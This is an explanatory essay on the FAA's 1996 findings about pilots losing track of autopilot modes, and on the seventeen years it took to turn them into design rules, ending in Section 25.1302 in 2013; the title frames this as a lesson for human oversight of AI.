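# From the FAA's 1996 findings on cockpit automation to the 2013 design rule, and what the delay suggests for human oversight of AI

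## What did the FAA find in 1996, and what did its design rules lack?

An airliner's autoflight system has four parts. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, the autothrottle sets engine thrust, the flight management computer stores the route and calculates the path, and the flight director shows pilots on their instruments how to follow that path by hand. By the mid-1990s, crews of highly automated jets spent much of a flight supervising this equipment.

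In June 1996 a team at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves airplane designs and regulates airlines, reported that pilots often lost track of what cockpit automation was doing and that the FAA's design rules for airliners barely dealt with the problem. The FAA first issued narrower rules on autopilots and cockpit alerts. It issued the general rule on design-related pilot error, Section 25.1302, in May 2013, almost seventeen years after the report. Newer laws rely on people to oversee AI systems, and aviation offers one of the few long records of what happens when a regulator depends on human supervision of complicated automation.

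### A descent that leaves its path

A mode is a state of the autoflight system that determines what the system controls and which target it follows. For example, before a descent in a Boeing airliner, the pilots enter a point that they must cross at a certain altitude and speed, and the flight management computer calculates a slope down to it. In vertical navigation (VNAV) path mode, the engines stay near idle, and the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to keep the airplane on the slope. Speed can vary within a tolerance.

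Now the airplane meets a tailwind that was not in the computer's calculations. The wind increases its speed over the ground, so it must descend more steeply through the air to stay on the same slope. With the engines already near idle, it speeds up. According to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, the message DRAG REQUIRED then appears on the pilots' computer display. If the speed is about to exceed a limit, the system switches from path mode to VNAV speed mode. The autopilot still moves the nose, but now does so to hold a target speed. It raises the nose, the speed settles, and the airplane drifts above the slope.

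An indirect mode change is one that the system makes without a direct command from the pilot. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), hereafter the 1996 report, gives the change from VNAV PTH to VNAV SPD as an example. The change appears in the mode annunciation, the cockpit display that names the active and armed modes. The 1996 report calls this cue subtle and adds that the airplane would probably miss its next altitude or speed restriction, and possibly later ones too.

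Mode awareness is the pilots' knowledge of which mode is active, what it is doing and what it will do next. The last two are harder to know than the first. A pilot can read VNAV SPD correctly and still expect the airplane to cross the point at the right height. One pilot told NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System that he or she had not realized that "the altitude restrictions are not in effect during a speed mode descent." The reporting system's bulletin, *CALLBACK*, describes a Boeing 737 crew who did not notice during a descent that the automation had dropped out of path mode, although the hazard was already known.

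Labels are part of the problem. *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function*, a study in NASA's technical archive, identifies two kinds of overloading. The single VNAV button has different effects in different situations, and the annunciation gives ambiguous feedback about what the function is doing. A pilot who knows the label may therefore not know how the function will behave.

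Indirect mode changes also happen on Airbus airplanes, and for reasons other than tailwinds. *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion*, published by Airbus, describes an event in which the crew changed the target altitude while the autopilot was capturing the old one. The system reverted to a mode that holds a rate or angle of descent or climb. This logic is meant to keep the airplane on its current trajectory when the pilots' new selection contradicts the active mode, and the Boeing logic is meant to guard against excessive speed. Each indirect change can make good engineering sense and still leave the pilots with a wrong idea of where the airplane is going.

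### Nagoya and the study that followed

The FAA began its study after a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed while approaching Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994. The pilots and autopilot had worked against each other. Only 7 of the 271 people on board survived, according to a letter that the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB (1994), sent to the FAA that August.

A pilot was flying the approach by hand when the crew accidentally triggered go-around mode, which adds thrust and takes the airplane up and away from the runway. According to the FAA team, the crew disconnected the autothrottle, but the extra power had carried the airplane above the glide slope, the radio beam that marks the descent to the runway. They pushed the nose down to get back to it, then engaged the autopilot. The autopilot was still in go-around mode, so it trimmed the airplane nose-up while the crew held the controls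 nose-down. The crew tried to climb away after an automatic low-speed protection had activated. By then the airplane was badly out of trim and at high thrust, and it stalled after they retracted the flaps too far.

Japan's investigators finished a month after the FAA team; the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) is dated 19 July. FlightGlobal reported that they faulted the design of the flight-control computer system, the pilots and the airline's training. The blame therefore fell on a design that the authorities had approved as well as on the crew's mistakes.

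The FAA office responsible for airliner design standards chartered its Human Factors Team on 1 March 1995 and gave it a year from its first meeting. Human factors is the study of how people perform with equipment and the design of equipment to suit them. The team had two co-chairs from the FAA and one, Kathy Abbott, from NASA. Its other members included test pilots, engineers and airline operations specialists from the FAA. They also included test pilots and a human factors specialist from the Joint Aviation Authorities, through which European regulators then worked together. Three academics, Robert Helmreich, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, advised the team.

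The team's charter covered the highly automated jets that the major airlines then flew: the Boeing 737, 757, 767, 747-400 and 777; the Airbus A300-600, A310, A320, A330 and A340; the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, MD-90 and MD-11; and two versions of the Fokker F28. The team visited the manufacturers, met airlines, pilots' unions and researchers, and read accident reports, scientific papers and pilots' confidential reports. It ran no experiments of its own because it lacked the time.

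Everywhere the team went, it heard that automation had surprised pilots. Pilots, including some with thousands of hours on the airplane, kept asking what the automation was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next. The team reported that mode awareness drew "a universal message of concern about each of the aircraft in our charter."

That phrase means that people raised the concern about every type. It does not show how often pilots lost track of a mode, which nobody had measured. The team also asked airlines directly whether their crews had experienced mode confusion, a question likely to prompt reports of it. An appendix of 24 accidents and incidents from 1972 to early 1996 mixes clear mode errors with cases where modes were not the issue, such as a crash in severe icing near Roselawn, Indiana.

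Pilots could miss mode annunciations because these competed for attention with larger, livelier displays of speed, altitude and attitude. When the autopilot was on, pilots often were not looking at the display where the annunciations appeared. Some manufacturers and airlines wanted crews to call out every mode change, while others thought this would be a distracting burden. On some airplanes a button lit up when a pilot pressed it, whether or not the mode had engaged, so checking the button could mislead the pilot.

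The team also found many modes. Those that a crew might use just to descend included vertical speed, flight level change, VNAV path, VNAV speed and flight path angle. No airline that addressed the subject used or needed all the modes on its airplanes, but each mode had at least one customer that wanted it. Similar modes also had different names. "Open descent" on an Airbus A320 worked much like "flight level change" on a Boeing.

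The team found that the new jets generally had a better safety record than the generation before them, but it worried that the record might hide future problems. People often told the team that a feature must be safe because it had not caused an accident. The team responded by examining the incidents that had come before the accidents. Three years before the Nagoya crash, an Airbus A310 went through several extreme pitch oscillations at Moscow after its pilot tried to counteract an autopilot that was flying a go-around, though the crew regained control. In January 1989, another crew accidentally pressed the go-around lever of an A300 on approach to Helsinki.

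### How the FAA approves an airliner

Before airlines can fly a new airplane, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations contains the US design rules for airliners and other large airplanes. The FAA sets a certification basis for each design, which specifies the rules the design must meet and the dated version of each. These are normally the versions in force when the manufacturer applies, so later rules normally don't apply to the design. The manufacturer then shows by analysis and test that the airplane complies, and FAA engineers and test pilots check the work.

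The FAA also issues advisory circulars, which are non-binding and describe an accepted way to comply with its rules. When it wants a new rule, it can turn to the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, through which industry, unions and authorities draft rules for it. The committee's harmonization working groups try to keep American and European rules alike.

The FAA team found several weaknesses in how this process handled pilots. Officials mostly assessed the cockpit as a whole during flight tests, near the end of development, when changes were expensive. If a change cost too much, the manufacturer might write a procedure to work around the problem, and a later revision of the procedure could bring the problem back. Without objective criteria, test pilots and engineers relied on their own judgment, and manufacturers complained that the answer depended on whom they asked. Applicants also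 argued successfully from precedent: "we certified it that way before, why can't we do it that way now?" The team thought this argument was sometimes fair, but in many other cases was not.

A crash near Strasbourg, France, in January 1992 shows how a confusing design could be approved. Pilots of the Airbus A320 used the same control panel to set either an angle or a rate of descent, and the two looked alike on the display. The evidence suggests that the Air Inter crew meant to fly an angle of 3.3 degrees but selected 3,300 feet per minute, which is far steeper. Crews had already made similar mistakes at Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990 and survived. Someone had raised the issue while the authorities were approving the airplane. The authorities accepted the design because they believed that the mode annunciations and other flight displays would clear up any confusion, and that crews would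 monitor the descent.

*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, March 1995) bears directly on that belief. In the experiment, 12 airline pilots flew simulated approaches using the flight path angle mode. On one approach the experimenter secretly triggered the vertical speed mode instead, and the airplane began to descend too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots failed to detect the high rate of descent before the airplane was well off the glide path. The study was small and tested a single error in a simulator, but most of the pilots failed to catch that error in time even though their task was to monitor the approach and they had displays for doing so. The authorities' assumption about the A320 needed at least a test of this kind, and no rule required one.

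### What Part 25 asked about pilots

An appendix to the 1996 report collects the provisions of Part 25 that concerned human performance. It runs to several pages, so the rules did address pilots, but only in certain respects.

More than a dozen provisions dealt with skill, strength or attention. A landing must not require exceptional piloting skill or alertness, for instance, and a pilot of normal skill must be able to recover from a stall in a turn. Another group dealt with the physical cockpit, including the direction a lever moves, the shape of a knob and the pilot's view outside. These rules suited an airplane flown by hand and remained useful, but they had little to do with supervising a computer.

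Workload was the main consideration beyond skill and layout. Section 25.1523 required a minimum crew large enough for safe operation, given each member's workload and how easily each could reach and operate the controls. A workload test is a poor way to detect lost mode awareness, because a cockpit with a low workload can still mislead its crew. In the tailwind descent, the pilots have very little to do, which is one reason they may not be watching.

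Two provisions did mention modes. Section 25.1329 required a display of the autopilot's current mode whenever the autopilot could be coupled to navigation equipment, and Section 25.1335 required the same for the flight director. The position of a selector switch was not sufficient under either section. A display that changed from VNAV PTH to VNAV SPD complied, and the manufacturer did not have to show that pilots noticed the change, understood it or could tell what would come next.

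One provision, section 25.1309, explicitly mentioned error. It required manufacturers to design systems, controls and their warnings to minimize crew errors that could create additional hazards. The FAA team knew of this clause and of a proposal under discussion to extend it, but judged that the analysis of human error was much too broad for that section. Section 25.1322, on warnings, was out of date. It prescribed the colors of warning lights, but the airplanes of 1996 also had chimes, spoken alerts and software that prioritized alerts.

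The FAA's advisory circulars already went further than its rules. Advisory Circular 25-11, on electronic displays, warned that "a legend change by itself is inadequate" to announce an automatic mode change, and suggested a box around the new text or about ten seconds of flashing. Another circular called for clear and unambiguous annunciation of flight management modes in the pilots' main field of view. Yet the team found that unless someone happened to be looking, crews easily missed mode changes even with a box or a few seconds of flashing.

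Part 25 had no general requirement to examine a cockpit for the errors it might induce. A manufacturer had to prove that its airplane needed no exceptional skill and did not overwork its crew, but it did not have to identify where an ordinary, attentive pilot with a light workload would predictably make mistakes, or work out the consequences. The team considered this analysis as fundamental as workload analysis.

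### What the 51 recommendations asked for

The team made 51 recommendations and chose not to rank them, partly because it feared the FAA would carry out only those at the top. The table counts each recommendation once, under its main request. Some would fit in two rows, so the lower figures could change slightly, but the first row is fairly clear-cut.

| Main request | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
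| A binding design rule | 4 | Evaluate cockpits for design-induced error; update the autopilot rule |
| Guidance or design standards short of a rule | 5 | Interim autopilot policy; principles for cockpit designers |
| Training, qualification or information for people | 16 | Teach pilots about mode hazards; train FAA staff in human factors |
| Research, reviews and analysis | 8 | Review all airliner autopilots; study why crews depart from procedures |
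| Encouragement and incentives | 8 | Encourage standard mode names and control panels |
| Data sharing, coordination, staffing and air traffic procedures | 10 | Share incident data; put human factors experts on certification teams |

Four out of 51 is not many for a team whose charter specifically included identifying concerns that needed new or revised regulations. Five recommendations open with "The FAA should require," but only one of them, Criteria-1, concerns design. The other four concern airlines, and cover manuals, training and the information that reaches pilots.

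In Criteria-1, the team asked the FAA to require an evaluation of every new cockpit for its susceptibility to design-induced errors and for the consequences of those errors. The team thought nobody could prevent all human error without also removing the flexibility that makes people useful in a cockpit, so it cared most about the consequences of errors. It also admitted that adequate methods for this evaluation might not exist yet.

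The 1996 report recommended rules that would make human performance part of the approval process from the early stages of design (Processes-2). The review would cover how understandable the modes were, what feedback they gave and how easily they led to error, both in new airplanes and in later modifications. The report also recommended updating the autopilot rule, Section 25.1329 (Criteria-3), and writing new versions of the rules on warnings and flight directors (Criteria-4). Criteria-4 also included a rule, outside Part 25, that would require airlines to report significant failures of cockpit automation.

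The team also made 16 recommendations on training and information, although it listed "just train the pilots more" among the misunderstandings it had met. A reasonable explanation is that a design rule applies to new airplanes, and thousands of pilots were already flying the old ones. The team described one of its main training recommendations as a temporary measure until design, training and procedures could deal with the problem more fully, but the measure would become permanent if no design rule followed.

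Most of the team's recommendations on display and control design were for voluntary measures. The team wanted the FAA to "encourage" standard layouts, mode names and symbols, but was wary of going further because rigid standards might block better designs. It also wanted the FAA to encourage work on displays that would reveal indirect mode changes and show what the airplane would do next. This recommendation was closely related to the main problem in the tailwind example, but it also placed no obligation on manufacturers.

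The team warned that better mode annunciation would not solve the problem unless designers also reconsidered how they defined the modes. A larger or brighter VNAV SPD shows the pilot that something has changed, but it does not reduce the number of modes, remove the differences between airplanes or show why the autopilot has stopped aiming for the next altitude restriction. The team thought the mode definitions on certain airplanes made more sense to a control engineer than to a pilot. Human factors specialists who joined a project after others had decided on the functions could improve the labels but not the functions themselves.

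Of the four requests for binding rules, Criteria-3 addressed this point most directly. The team wanted whoever rewrote the autopilot rule to consider the complexity and growing number of modes, as well as how the modes are indicated to pilots. It set no limit on complexity or number, and it acknowledged that reducing the number would be hard while different airlines kept asking for different modes.

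The team said it expected resistance. Learmount wrote in *Flight International* at the time that modern cockpits were "full of traps for pilots" and that the recommended improvements might take "the next five or more years." He also reported that the FAA and NASA had set up a team to plan the work. On 24 January 1997, seven months after the team's report was published, a British transport minister told the House of Commons that the FAA had yet to respond to the recommendations (Hansard, 1997).

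## How long did each rule take, and at which stage did the time pass?

After the 1996 report, the FAA took a little under ten years to rewrite its autopilot rule, Section 25.1329, which deals directly with modes. It took a little over fourteen years to rewrite its rule on cockpit alerts, Section 25.1322, and seventeen years to issue Section 25.1302.

| | Flight guidance systems (25.1329) | Alerts (25.1322) | Design-related error (25.1302) |
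|---|---|---|---|
| FAA gives the advisory committee the task | 28 August 1997 | 23 April 2002 | 22 July 1999 |
| FAA proposes a rule | 13 August 2004 | 9 July 2009 | 3 February 2011 |
| FAA publishes the final rule | 11 April 2006 | 2 November 2010 | 3 May 2013 |
| Rule takes effect | 11 May 2006 | 3 January 2011 | 2 July 2013 |
| Time from the 1996 report to the final rule | 9.8 years | 14.4 years | 16.9 years |

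All three sections were still in Part 25 in July 2026, according to *Airworthiness Standards* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

### The flight guidance rule of 2006

The FAA began with the autopilot. In August 1997, fourteen months after the 1996 report, it gave the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee 18 months to update the US rules on autopilots and flight directors and align them with Europe's. According to the notice that opens the FAA's *Task 1* (1997), the work included reviewing what the NTSB, the FAA's Human Factors Team and a European human factors group had recommended about crew error and cockpit automation, and proposing any amendments that would resolve those recommendations.

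Its working group took 56 months. In January 2002, at the group's fifteenth full meeting, three industry objections were still open. New wording in the draft advisory circular settled one. The other two concerned how much flight testing a manufacturer must do, particularly in icing, and protection against flying too fast or too slow. Neither was about modes. For both, the American and European authorities offered to explain the rule's intent in its preamble, the explanatory text that the FAA publishes with a rule. The trade associations then realized that a working group could not submit preamble text, so they sent a letter with the words they wanted. The committee sent the package to the FAA on 26 April 2002.

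The FAA published its proposal, *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), 28 months later. In the meantime, the agency rewrote the committee's limits on how sharply the airplane may move when the autopilot engages or disconnects, and the committee accepted the changes. Ten commenters responded to the proposal. The FAA clarified one paragraph, made no substantive changes and published the final rule 20 months after the proposal.

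During the comment period, the FAA and Dassault, a French manufacturer, disagreed about how much a designer may expect of a pilot. The FAA wanted to treat it as a normal event when a pilot pushes against an engaged autopilot, as the Nagoya crew had done. Dassault supported reasonable protection but argued that the pilot in command was primarily responsible for operating the system properly, which required knowledge of the system and correct procedures. The FAA replied in *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (Federal Register, 2006) that pilots do not always follow their training on this point and that the result must be safe anyway. The final rule therefore prohibits an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew overrides it.

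The old rule covered only the current mode. Paragraph (i) of the new rule, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, requires the airplane to indicate "the current mode of operation, including any armed modes, transitions, and reversions." An armed mode is waiting to take over when a condition is met, such as reaching a chosen altitude. A transition is a change from one mode to another, and a reversion is a fallback to a different mode, often without a command from the pilot. European rules already required a display of armed modes, so only transitions and reversions were new in both the US and Europe.

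Paragraph (i) also requires manufacturers to design the whole system, including its controls, displays and alerts, so that pilots make as few mistakes as possible and are not confused about what it is doing or how it works. This was a binding rule on mode awareness, seven years before Section 25.1302. In an interview for the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine (Lacagnina, 2006), Kathy Abbott, who co-chaired the 1996 team and had since moved from NASA to the FAA, named the new flight guidance rule among the improvements since the report.

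The rule covers reversions like the switch from VNAV PTH to VNAV SPD in the descent with an unexpected tailwind. But the airplane already displayed that switch in 1996, and the complaint then was that pilots missed it or did not understand what would follow. The requirement to minimize confusion addresses that complaint, while the requirement to indicate reversions adds little. The FAA also defined a flight guidance system as the autopilot, autothrust and flight director, together with their displays and alerts. It left out the functions of the flight management computer, including the construction of the flight path. The rule therefore applies to the mode label shown during the descent but not to the calculation of the descent path. It also does not limit the number or complexity of modes, which the 1996 team had wanted the rule's drafters to consider.

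According to the Federal Register, large airliners already met the key provisions voluntarily, so the FAA attributed the rule's costs and benefits to business jets. It estimated that better mode awareness and annunciation would have a one-time cost of $120,000 and add almost nothing to the cost of each airplane built. The estimate could mean either that manufacturers had improved their airliners since 1996 or that the rule required little more than the displays the 1996 team had criticized.

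The rule applied to new designs and to some changes to old ones. A company that only replaced an analog autopilot with a digital one could normally choose to meet an earlier version.

While the committee worked, the FAA's guidance on autopilots still dated from 1968. The FAA says it filled the gaps with interim policy and with issue papers, which set out how a particular applicant should deal with a particular problem. The new rule also incorporated Section 25.1335, the separate rule on flight directors. This addressed part of Criteria-4, the 1996 recommendation for new rules on both flight directors and warnings.

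### The alerting rule of 2010

The rule on warnings took longer and is less clearly connected to the 1996 report. The FAA eventually wrote the new version that the report had asked for, but the report may not have been the reason. In its proposal, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2009), the FAA gave other reasons for the change. One was the age of the existing rule, which had taken effect in 1977 and had never been amended. Another was advice from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group, which in May 2001 called for "smart" alerting systems that would produce fewer nuisance alerts and hold back some alerts at busy moments such as the takeoff roll.

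The committee received its task in April 2002, almost six years after the report. The proposal came 87 months later, and the final rule 16 months after that.

The old rule prescribed colors for warning lights. The new one, in the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), defines three levels of alert. A warning requires the crew to be aware and respond immediately, a caution requires them to be aware immediately and respond later, and an advisory requires them to be aware and perhaps respond later. Warnings and cautions must reach the pilots through at least two senses, for example with a light and a chime. Every alert must disappear when its cause ends, and designers must minimize the effects of false and nuisance alerts.

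All eighteen commenters were broadly in favor, and their greatest concern was color. Airbus used yellow throughout its cockpits for purposes other than alerts, and Boeing used amber for both cautions and advisories. The FAA agreed to allow amber and yellow advisories. It still limited the use of red, amber and yellow outside alerts, because pilots who see those colors all the time may stop reacting to them.

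The alerting rule matters less for mode awareness than the flight guidance rule does. The FAA defines an alert as an indication that draws the crew's attention to a non-normal condition. An autopilot that gives up a descent path to protect the airplane's speed is working as its designers intended, so the rule does not clearly require an alert. Until it updated the 1977 alerting rule, the FAA also worked around the old text by writing issue papers and special conditions (requirements for a single design) whenever an applicant wanted to install an alerting system that the rule did not address.

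### The general rule of 2013, stage by stage

Section 25.1302 answers Criteria-1 and Processes-2, the 1996 recommendations on design-induced error and human performance. The table divides its path into four stages.

| Stage | Dates | Months | In Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 report to committee task | 18 June 1996 to 22 July 1999 | 37 | The Joint Aviation Authorities develop the common design rules |
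| Task to working group's final report | 22 July 1999 to 15 June 2004 | 59 | EASA takes over certification in September 2003 |
| Final report to proposed rule | 15 June 2004 to 3 February 2011 | 80 | EASA adopts the same requirements in 2006 or 2007 |
| Proposed rule to final rule | 3 February 2011 to 3 May 2013 | 27 | The requirements are already in effect |

The stages add up to 203 months. The FAA took 80 of those months, about two-fifths, to publish a proposal after receiving the working group's report. Including the last stage, 107 months passed after the working group finished, more than half of the total.

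During the first stage, the FAA had begun work on autopilots but had not yet asked the committee for a general rule on error. The committee's record, the FAA's *Flight Crew Error* (1999), dates that request to 22 July 1999, almost two years after the autopilot task.

The Human Factors Harmonization Working Group carried out the second stage. According to the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), its task was to review the existing regulations and recommend how to address the contribution of cockpit design and certification to crew error. The group acknowledged that many existing rules, including those on training, licensing and operations, already took pilots' abilities into account. It also noted that design features can contribute to error, and it recommended more explicit requirements for avoiding and managing such errors. The group also advised the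 separate working group that was drafting the alerting rule.

The third stage began on 15 June 2004, when the group delivered its final report. The drafting seems to have been largely finished by then. The FAA later said that Section 25.1302 implemented the group's recommendations, and EASA used them to write the same requirements into its own rules. The FAA still had to prepare a proposal, an economic analysis and a draft advisory circular, and it published all three in February 2011.

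The agency completed other work on cockpits during the same 80 months. It proposed the flight guidance rule two months after the human factors report arrived and made it final in 2006, and it also proposed and issued the alerting rule. In 2006 it joined the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in a study to update the 1996 report, because incident reports suggested that crews were still having trouble with automation. Lacagnina wrote that October that the study would need about 30 months. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) delivered the update on 8 September 2013, about ten weeks after the general rule that the 1996 report had called for took effect.

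In the last stage, the FAA accepted comments for two months, until 4 April 2011. Six organizations commented: Airbus, Boeing, Cessna, Garmin, Mitsubishi and the Air Line Pilots Association. None opposed the rule, although Cessna and Garmin expected showing compliance to be expensive. The FAA clarified one sentence of the rule and published the final version 25 months after comments closed.

The three rules were delayed at different stages. For the flight guidance rule, the committee's work was the longest stage, taking 56 of the 118 months, and the FAA then took half as long to turn the result into a proposal. For the general rule, the working group took about as long, 59 months, but the FAA took almost three times as long to write a proposal as it had for flight guidance. For the alerts rule, 70 months passed before the committee received a task. Public comment and the final decision took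 16 to 27 months for each rule.

### When Europe adopted the general rule

The European date shows how soon a regulator could act on the 2004 report. According to the FAA, EASA adopted the requirements in 2006 and included them in Amendment 3 to CS-25, the European equivalent of Part 25, but Amendment 3 appears to date from September 2007.

The later date is more likely. The FAA's preambles sometimes contain chronological errors. The preamble to the flight guidance rule attributes NTSB recommendation A-92-035 to the 1994 Nagoya crash, but the "92" in the number means the recommendation was issued in 1992. The preamble also describes the Human Factors Team, which reported in 1996, as a response to recommendations from 1998 and 1999.

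EASA was faster than the FAA whichever date is used. It took at most 39 months to get from the working group's report to a binding text, while the FAA took 107 months. The European requirements were in place more than three years before the FAA proposed its own, and at least five and a half years before it made them final.

But Europe was behind the United States on the flight guidance rule. EASA was still proposing its version in 2006, the year the American rule took effect. The background in that proposal, *NPA No 18-2006* (2006), starts with the FAA team's June 1996 report.

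## Why did the rules take so long?

The longest delay in the rule's history was the 80 months between the working group's final report and the FAA's proposal. The FAA did not explain this delay when it issued Section 25.1302 in 2013, so any account of it is partly inference. A suggested cause should at least fit the stage where the delay occurred. For example, a problem that slowed the drafting in 2001 does not explain why the FAA still had not published the draft in 2009.

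The best explanation for the longest stage is that the FAA gave the rule low priority and was slow to write rules anyway. From 2007 at the latest, manufacturers had to meet the same requirements to win European approval for new designs, so an American rule would have changed little. The earlier stages were slow for other reasons, the most important of which was probably technical.

### No agreed test for a confusing design

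An engineer can load an airliner seat until it breaks and compare the result with a number in the regulations. In 1996 nobody had an equivalent test for whether a cockpit leads ordinary pilots into mistakes. The FAA team wrote that people readily agreed automation should be centered on the pilot but found it much harder to agree on how. It thought the FAA's test pilots generally judged cockpits well, but their judgment was no substitute for a systematic study of typical airline pilots. They also did not always try out equipment the way a two-person airline crew would use it.

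The FAA could amend existing rules for autopilots and alerts, but it had almost nothing to amend for design-related error. The working group had to decide what a manufacturer should demonstrate and how, which probably accounts for much of the first eight years. However, the group took 59 months, only three more than the group that rewrote the autopilot rule, so the novelty of the subject may have added less time than one would expect.

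The problem remained when the FAA published its proposal in 2011. Cessna, which makes business jets, told the agency that regulators had little experience in judging compliance with the proposal's "highly subjective criteria." It predicted that different authorities, and offices within the same authority, would disagree. The FAA replied that "it is the lack of any criteria that leads to differences." It expected the rule, its advisory circular and a common text with Europe to reduce disagreement, and it planned to refine the methods as officials and manufacturers gained experience.

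That reply is reasonable, since manufacturers had complained in 1996 that the answer depended on whom they asked, and officials then had no shared standard. But the reply also shows that the FAA was willing to adopt the rule before anyone had perfected the methods, and it could have done so on the same grounds in 2005.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which updated the 1996 report, found that regulators had learned more about human performance. Yet it repeated, almost word for word, the 1996 passage saying that test pilots must rely on subjective evaluation because they lack objective criteria and methods. Manufacturers again said that results depended on which official was involved. Because this problem persisted after the FAA adopted the rule, it cannot be what stopped the agency from adopting the rule earlier.

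### Training and voluntary measures came first

An airline can change a training course far faster than a regulator can change a design rule, and the course reaches pilots of airplanes that are already flying. By 2013, according to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, many airlines had emphasized mode awareness more in training, and many had written policies on how crews should use automation. The group again recommended starting with training, with better training and procedures for mode awareness in the near term and fewer, simpler modes with better feedback in the longer term. For flight management computers, it likewise recommended training and guidance first and research on new interfaces later.

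This helps explain how the industry could respond to the 1996 report without a general design rule, but it explains the FAA's own pace less well. The agency gave its advisory committee the autopilot task only 14 months after the report, so it was not waiting to see whether training would be enough. Different parts of the FAA also handle design and training. They share the agency's rulemaking office, lawyers and economists, but the officials revising pilot training requirements would not otherwise have been drafting Section 25.1302.

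Binding rules on training were also slow to change, while most of the fast changes were voluntary. In September 2013, the FAA and industry had still not finished an extensive effort to update the requirements for pilot qualification.

### The obstacles that the 1996 team predicted

The FAA team expected resistance. It foresaw possible shortages of people, money and time, and thought a manufacturer that improved a cockpit for safety reasons might be sued over the older version. It also thought organizations might protect their territory and blame each other, as several had already done in meetings with the team. The team had heard many complaints that the FAA scrutinized the industry too closely.

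The report devoted more space to misunderstandings of human factors. Some people assumed that anyone could do human factors work because everyone is human. Others thought that experienced pilots were experts in it, or that a company with a human factors department must be applying its expertise in design. Some treated an evaluation as a vote and passed a design if more than half of the pilots liked it, although a cockpit that suits nine pilots in ten can still mislead the tenth. Learmount reported that the team thought the industry misunderstood human factors more than it undervalued the field.

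Later evidence supports the prediction about liability. Manufacturers told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group that concern about lawsuits sometimes discouraged them from sharing data on weaknesses in their designs. The group added that companies sometimes held back an improvement because it might look like an admission that the product was defective. Some airlines, similarly worried, would not give the group their pilots' voluntary safety reports after lawyers used such reports in a civil case after an accident.

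Liability can therefore explain why companies were slow to improve cockpits voluntarily, but not why the FAA was slow to write a rule. If anything, it was a reason to write one, since a company that changes its design because the law requires it admits much less fault than one that does so by choice.

The published records of the three rulemakings show little sign of turf battles between offices or organizations, though there were disagreements about flight testing, warning colors and cost.

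The Human Factors Team also feared that the FAA would forget the effort and shelve the report, so it asked for an implementation team with members from each affected FAA office, the European authorities and the Human Factors Team itself. The implementation team would rank the recommendations, draw up a schedule, help find staff and money, and keep senior managers informed of progress.

It is unclear whether the FAA ever formed such a team. A decade after the 1996 report, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group was asked to review the outstanding recommendations, and it published their status in an appendix to its 2013 report. This suggests, but does not prove, that nobody had tracked the recommendations continuously.

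### Rare accidents make a weak economic case

A US agency may propose or adopt a rule only if it determines that the benefits justify the costs. Most of the benefit of a safety rule usually comes from preventing accidents. An analyst estimates how many accidents of the relevant kind would happen without the rule, what share the rule would prevent, and the value of the lives and property saved.

The first number is small because airline accidents are rare. The second is very uncertain for design-related error. The FAA team reported that pilot error was a major factor in two-thirds to three-quarters of all accidents, but training, fatigue or an air traffic instruction may contribute as much to a pilot's mistake as a confusing display does.

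The team anticipated this problem. It wrote of "economic pressures that inhibit making safety changes" when no accident clearly calls for them, and added that these pressures sometimes prevent changes even when one does. In 2013 the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group described the cost-benefit case for further safety rules as "very challenging" because accident rates were at a historic low. US officials had in the 1990s endorsed a goal of zero accidents, but an official goal does not increase a rule's calculated benefits.

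A change that followed directly from a crash could be much quicker. On the A300-600, pushing hard enough on the control column disconnected the autopilot in every mode except go-around, the mode that was active in the Nagoya crash. European authorities had required this exception because crews might need an automatic go-around late in a landing in near-zero visibility, and a pilot could otherwise interrupt it by accident. According to Learmount, they dropped the requirement in March 1996 as a direct result of the crash, less than two years after it. Deleting one requirement is easier than writing a general rule, but this change also followed an accident that showed exactly what to fix, and Section 25.1302 had no such accident behind it.

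Even so, the economic test explains only part of the wait after 2004. The FAA justified its flight guidance rule in 2006, when airline accidents were already rare. Europe then completely removed the difficulty of meeting that test for Section 25.1302.

The FAA concluded in 2013 that the rule would add no costs or safety benefits beyond those of the European requirements, which would apply whether or not the agency adopted the rule. Manufacturers already met those requirements or intended to, and the FAA expected every company that applied for a US type certificate for a new transport airplane to seek European approval too.

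The FAA wrote that complying with the requirements increased safety, because crews would make fewer errors and would catch or limit more of the errors they did make. But it credited this benefit to the European rule, which left the value of international cooperation as the only benefit of the American one.

Cessna and the avionics maker Garmin disputed the claim about costs. Cessna expected to pay for human factors specialists and a more methodical way of showing compliance. The FAA answered that Cessna would have to pay those costs under the European rule anyway.

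Garmin raised an objection that was harder to answer. It wrote that "very few applicants have truly complied with the EASA rule," because companies had designed few entirely new airplanes since 2006 and most projects modified old ones. The FAA replied that the new rule would add to the cost of a modification only if the company did not plan to seek European approval and the rule became part of the certification basis. It added that it had already counted such costs in an earlier rule on modified airplanes. This reply addressed the costs, but if Garmin was right, the industry in 2011 mostly intended to comply and had not yet done so, and most of the safety benefits that the FAA credited to Europe had not yet occurred.

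The European rule gave the FAA a way around the cost-benefit problem by September 2007, but the FAA took another 41 months to publish a proposal, so that problem alone probably doesn't explain the delay.

### Working with Europe

European authorities were involved from the beginning. When the FAA team finished its report in 1996, the Joint Aviation Authorities had just formed a human factors steering group, which planned to set up a working group on the team's recommendations. The FAA had already named two people to attend as observers. A joint draft has to satisfy two sets of regulators as well as manufacturers and pilots' unions, so harmonization may have slowed the drafting.

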